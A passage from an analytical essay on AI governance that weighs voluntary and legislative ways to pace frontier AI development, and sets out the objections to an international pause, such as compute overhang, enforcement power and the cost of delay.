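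One form of support would be an exemption from antitrust law, modelled on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the US government sponsor agreements between companies if the attorney general first finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

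An antitrust exemption that let companies slow AI development together would have to specify what they could agree on, such as testing periods or a cap on training, and bar them from discussing prices, wages or customers. Government officials would need to attend the meetings, and the exemption should expire unless Congress renews it. It would also have to protect companies from lawsuits under state law. Even then, it would not apply in the European Union, where fines for illegal agreements can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales.

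*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has some basis, because an agreement that did slow AI down for safety could also protect its members from competing with one another, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose came first. If Congress set the limits itself, the companies would only have to obey them and would not need an exemption.

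### Investors and the bills to come

Investors weaken two more of the conditions, because delay makes a joint slowdown less profitable and slowing down alone more costly. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to cover the commitments, even if all revenue went toward them. If revenue instead kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done, it would take less than two years.

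These commitments are therefore a bet on rapid growth, which so far has depended on better models. A short delay in training wouldn't ruin the company, since it could use the idle chips to serve customers, but a slowdown of a year or two might leave it paying for data centres without the new models it had expected to bring in customers.

The stock market is a newer source of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November at $83 and had dipped below that price the week before the second essay came out. On the morning of its publication, they rose about 8% to $98.85. One morning is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic at a six-week delay. The company had also warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

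Foreign competition makes even a joint American slowdown less attractive. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so if American companies all stopped for longer than that, they might lose their advantage in the products people can buy. Amodei rejects a full halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep the chip controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety.

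### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

Five days after Amodei's first essay, the media scholar Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In his newsletter's summary of the piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Trent is blunter, writing that the word "frontier" works like a moat around the companies already there.

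Karpf also criticizes the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Amodei uses the comparison to show that outsiders can work inside a company, but banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. METR has no such power over Anthropic, which invited it in.

Amodei said in September that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff, which pushes its competitors to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

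Outsiders can't settle a dispute about motives, but they can more easily judge the likely effects of each rule. If every company has to wait 90 days after each new frontier model, their order stays the same, which suits the leader. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, competitors can use the time to catch up, and the leader loses the most. Inspections and paperwork are a small expense for a company with Anthropic's revenue and a large one for a start-up, so a rule that protected competition would exempt small developers whose models are far behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay so far bind only Anthropic, so they are hard to explain as an attack on smaller rivals.

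On the remedy, the two men are closer than the argument suggests. Karpf wants government penalties behind the rules, and Amodei's second essay asks for legislation. The essay lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test them and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance.
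5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. A California law that Anthropic supported already requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, all five principles together may not be enough.

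### From promises to duties

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress or in draft on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of companies from the start.

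Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but they could use it internally before then. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others without being told to, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

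Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by pausing advanced AI development and outlawing both superintelligence and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| Restraint | Voluntary version | Proposal that would make it a duty |
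|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic's agreement with METR | SAFE AI Act |
| Outside assessment of models | The White House accord | MONITOR Act, through approval before release |
| Limits on speed | Anthropic's 14-day wait | SAFE AI Act, if the government uses the power |
| A halt | None | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more ready to act than the Republicans. Outside Congress, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. But unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would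 also take effect only 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, at least a year after the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

A national law would change AI companies' incentives in ways their own promises can't. Penalties would make it less rewarding to race past a cautious competitor, and a company that slowed down would risk less because its American competitors would have to do the same. It could also trust them more, since an official with legal powers would be checking their compliance. Foreign companies would remain a problem that only an agreement with their governments could address.

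That agreement would depend on national law, because in the United States most treaties that regulate private conduct have no direct effect on companies until Congress passes a law to carry them out. For example, the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that let international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and the first inspections of those plants took place in 2000. Without a similar law for AI, a president who promised China a cap on training would have to enforce it with older emergency powers, and any company that objected could sue the government.

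## Could international rules make the danger worse?

Some of the sharpest warnings about an AI treaty come from people who take the danger seriously. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Bostrom is a philosopher who helped start the debate about superintelligence. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports slowing AI down but still worries about several of these dangers. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) Most of the objections apply to any serious rules, but two, the build-up of chips and the harm from delay, apply mainly to a halt or a long slowdown.

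### Leaving the field to the reckless

An agreement slows only the parties that keep it. If careful developers stop and others continue, the most advanced AI will come from people who care less about safety. Christian Chung, a former American intelligence officer, estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung fears that Washington could give up this lead in a trade deal. Anthropic has written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

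In June 2026, however, Anthropic also said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", as Philstar (2026) reported. The company wanted the major developers in several countries to stop together, under rules that everyone could verify. It objects to stopping alone. In the race simulation described earlier, a risk limit in one country raised the risk to the world, which supports that objection.

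Rules that cover everyone on paper can also fail. Bostrom points out that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where there is less outside oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A government could also run a secret project. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a halt, so Carlsmith expects limits on compute to work for at least a few years but doubts that they could work for decades.

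An agreement that lets some development continue could even help governments that cheat. Before approving a new model, international officials would have to study the developer's evidence that it is safe, and that evidence may reveal the developer's best algorithms. An official who secretly works for a rival government could pass those algorithms to that government's hidden project. Carlsmith considers this a serious barrier and has no firm solution.

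Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the case for racing by arguing that coming first would not end the danger. AI could cause several independent catastrophes at different stages, including one in which people gradually hand over power to AI systems that do what each user wants. If there were four independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34%. Having several risks makes the lead less valuable, though a reckless leader could still increase each one.

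The objection is strong against limits that one country accepts unconditionally, but weaker against a mutual agreement that covers military projects and lets each side respond to cheating. The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which the United States sets limits it can accept alone, tightens them if China adopts similar ones, and relaxes them if China speeds up. Nobody knows whether China would follow. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China had spent the year closing the gap and building a rival governance body.

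### Chips and ideas pile up

A halt on training doesn't by itself stop chip production or research. Bostrom warns that a large reserve of hardware and algorithms, called an overhang, could make AI advance suddenly when the halt ends, and that this would be riskier than steady progress.

Suppose the compute available to developers keeps doubling every six months during a two-year halt. After four doublings, they would have 16 times as much. If governments then lifted every limit at once, a developer could start a training run 16 times as large as the last one before the halt. Without a halt, developers would have reached that size over two years and could have learned from the models in between. Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, as in Carlsmith's estimate, each unit of compute would become eight times as effective over two years.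 The first run after the halt could then achieve what would have taken 128 times the last run's compute with the old algorithms.

Governments could limit chip production, or restart gradually by raising a cap on training runs. The table leaves out improvements in algorithms and sets both total compute and the largest training run before the halt at 1.

| Terms of the halt | Compute when it ends | Largest run allowed on the first day | Time until developers may use all their compute |
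|---|---|---|---|
| No other limits | 16 | 16 | None |
| Chip output stays at its initial rate | 3.8 | 3.8 | None |
| New chips only replace old ones | 1 | 1 | None |
| Cap on runs doubles every six months after the halt | 16 | 1 | Never |
| Cap on runs doubles every three months after the halt | 16 | 1 | Two years |
| Steady chip output, and a cap that doubles every six months | 3.8 | 1 | About 15 months |

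Holding chip output steady during a two-year pause prevents most of the buildup of compute. Compute that doubles every six months is growing at a yearly rate of about 1.4 times the existing stock, so two years of output fixed at that rate add 2.8 times the original stock. Raising the cap on compute gradually after the pause prevents a sudden jump in use only while everyone obeys the cap. If chip production keeps growing, a cap that doubles every six months never catches up with the available compute, and anyone who breaks the agreement can use 16 times the permitted amount.

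A reserve of chips can also make a restart safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a developer with more compute can repeat its original schedule using a smaller share of its total. After a two-year halt, a company that used to devote half its compute to capability research could keep to the old pace with 1/32 of its compute and use much of the rest for safety. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause used partly for safety research, followed by a return to the old pace, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

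Even if researchers learn nothing about safety, an early 12-month pause followed by a fast restart lowers the risk by about five percentage points in this model, because the world spends less time with each dangerous system before the next arrives. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The model assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about an overhang deny.

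*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no historical examples, although its writer later noted a possible exception in a comment, the US navy between the world wars. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects progress after a pause to fall somewhere between resuming at the old rate and catching up completely. Progress would not catch up completely because developers would have missed some of the feedback that helps them improve.

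The objection is therefore a strong one against a halt that ends suddenly after chip production has continued to grow. Limiting chips and restarting gradually would address much of it, but not the eightfold gain from algorithms. The AI Futures Project adds that companies could use a pause to prepare training data for when it ends.

### Too much power for the enforcer

Carlsmith's main fear is that an international agreement would concentrate power. Inside a country, a regulator can approve products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Hostile states have no neutral regulator that they all trust with their secrets. This pushes governments towards running one shared project or letting the strongest country enforce the rules by military superiority. Whoever controlled the project or the enforcement might face no effective opposition.

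The second part of the worry is that finding every secret group working on algorithms could require governments to watch researchers all over the world. Carlsmith finds this much more frightening than monitoring chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A against a version of this charge. A government that wanted to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers might need 5–10% of the world's supply, which it could not collect in secret, so nobody has to monitor home computers. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the options under Plan A would include tradable limits on production or chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. This defence depends on Plan A's high limit and doesn't work for the MIRI draft, whose much lower limit would reach home computers within a few years.

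The MIRI draft's designers have responded to some of the criticism. Abecassis, one of them, says they moved from a highly centralised authority to a body that helps countries coordinate. Scher and colleagues admit their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the current course is worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains how unregulated progress could concentrate power too. People with secret access to the best systems could manipulate officials, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize control.

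Some rules are also easier to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on how companies use their compute would apply equally to every frontier company, while a limit based on experts' estimates of risk would give a hostile government more room to punish a company it disliked. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting expiry dates. These measures would make a body that inspects large data centres acceptable to many people. They would do less to address objections to a single world project or to policing research, both of which remain dangerous even if the first people in charge mean well.

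### People who die while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 124 million over a two-year halt in AI development. Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, and compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people now have an average of 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it immediately raises life expectancy even with a 96% chance that AI kills everyone.

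That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When delay is possible, people should wait as long as safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than they lose to ordinary deaths. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment comes when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate now, *n* is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose this work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% then means launching when the risk is 19%. Carlsmith thinks that 2.5% is too high, because only about 0.75% of people die each year. With that figure, the threshold is 6%.

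| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year | Best delay with 0.75% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The lower death rate is more accurate for the next few years, while the higher one accounts for people now alive growing old. So the model doesn't clearly support haste, even if its assumptions are right.

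The model is also narrow because it counts only people alive today. Bostrom wrote below the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. If future generations count, the harm from a delay is much smaller compared with extinction. A delay would still do some harm, because the world would remain exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent.

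In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years once developers have built AI that could do most mental work, because researchers could then study the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice fits Plan A's late pause better than MIRI's early halt, though Bostrom says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He also describes an agreement he thinks might be workable, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

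Money is also at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. In Gan's scenario, customers under the cheapest safety plan of its type lose about half the value of AI services in the first two years but only 4% over five years, and the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. People would also keep today's AI. Daniel Kokotajlo expects that even if capabilities were frozen at their current level, AI would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

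The harm caused by delay is a good reason to reject an endless halt, or one that would last until AI is proven perfectly safe. Bostrom fears that a temporary ban could become permanent by habit, so it is important to have clear conditions for ending it. The harm caused by delay is a weak objection to a pause of a few years, unless the danger is small or safety research is making little or no progress.

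### A weak agreement could be worse than none

Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", rules that create paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the real danger. Leaders could cite such rules as a reason not to do more. If a pause came too early, people might also conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

In Gan's model, a seemingly cautious rule can increase the risk of catastrophe if the extra time it provides doesn't lead to useful safety research. The rule requires companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, which cuts the share left for capability research from half to 7.7%. Reaching expert-level AI then takes 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by about five percentage points, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.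 In ten versions of the model where safety research works to varying degrees, the same rule lowers the chance by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

The record so far supports part of this objection. The Seoul summit's promise of risk thresholds went unfulfilled in Paris, and one of President Trump's advisers treated the White House accord as settling the matter. There is less evidence that failed efforts exhaust political will. The six-month pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 never happened and no catastrophe followed, yet the heads of four leading companies endorsed a slower pace in 2026. A modest agreement would be less likely to mislead if it listed the dangers it did not cover and set a date for governments to decide on stronger measures.

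### Advertising the prize

Negotiations could also persuade governments that AI is worth racing for. If leaders hear that AI is so powerful that countries may need to bomb one another's data centres to stop it, they might build more data centres. Bostrom lists this risk. Axios quotes a related warning from Alex Zhao, a scientist at OpenAI, who compared the race to the Manhattan Project and feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

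This warning applies less to the United States and China, since the chip controls and the talk of AI supremacy show that they already consider AI strategically important. Countries without frontier companies could learn more from a treaty about the advantages they lack.

Talk of a decisive moment in the AI race may do more damage than talk of limits. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that a window of about two years will settle the contest, and notes that Dario Amodei had expected the crucial AI in 2026 or 2027 before the company wrote about 2028. A government that believes in such a window will think it has little time for diplomacy. Negotiators could avoid reinforcing this belief by concentrating on accidents that would hurt both sides and by promising access to the benefits of AI. That would probably help, but a treaty banning superintelligence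 would still make it clear why anyone might want it.

### Answers that get in each other's way

No single design answers all six objections, because a remedy for one often makes another worse.

| Objection | Rules it mainly affects | Design that helps | Price of that design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reckless get ahead | Any rules, above all one-sided ones | Inspections that include military sites, and a right to respond to cheating | More intrusion and more power for inspectors |
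| Chips and ideas pile up | A halt | Limits on chip production and a gradual restart | Less computing power for customers |
| The enforcer becomes too powerful | Any rules with strong enforcement | Divided oversight that monitors chips more than people | More room for secret research |
| Delay costs lives and wealth | A halt or long slowdown | A short, late pause with an end date | Little margin if safety work takes longer |
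| Weak rules give false assurance | Voluntary or narrow rules | Stated gaps and a date for stronger measures | Harder to negotiate |
| Talks advertise the prize | Any rules presented as a contest for dominance | Talks about shared accidents and benefits | The hardest questions wait |

The hardest goals to reconcile are catching secret projects and limiting the power of those who look for them. A short pause makes this easier, because governments can rely on counting chips for a few years before secret research becomes the main threat.

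### What if the danger is small?

Some people reject the premise behind these arguments. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread through the economy, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict development. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, writes that the public seems to expect harms, such as unemployment, that have not yet appeared and may never appear, but still sees good reasons for fear.

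If they are right, a halt would give up a great deal for very little. The models above give some idea of how small the risk from AI would have to be for that to hold. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% and safety work removed a tenth of it each year, a year's delay would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from other causes at about 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, the two effects would cancel out and the delay would have no overall benefit, even if future generations count as much as people alive today. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 20%, a year's delay would lower it by 2 points while adding the same 0.1 points of risk from other causes.

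Doubt about the risk is a much weaker reason to oppose hotlines, shared tests or a register of chips, because these cost little and do not stop development. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". A sceptic could support it in case the risk proves real, provided that any later decision to slow or stop development required new evidence.
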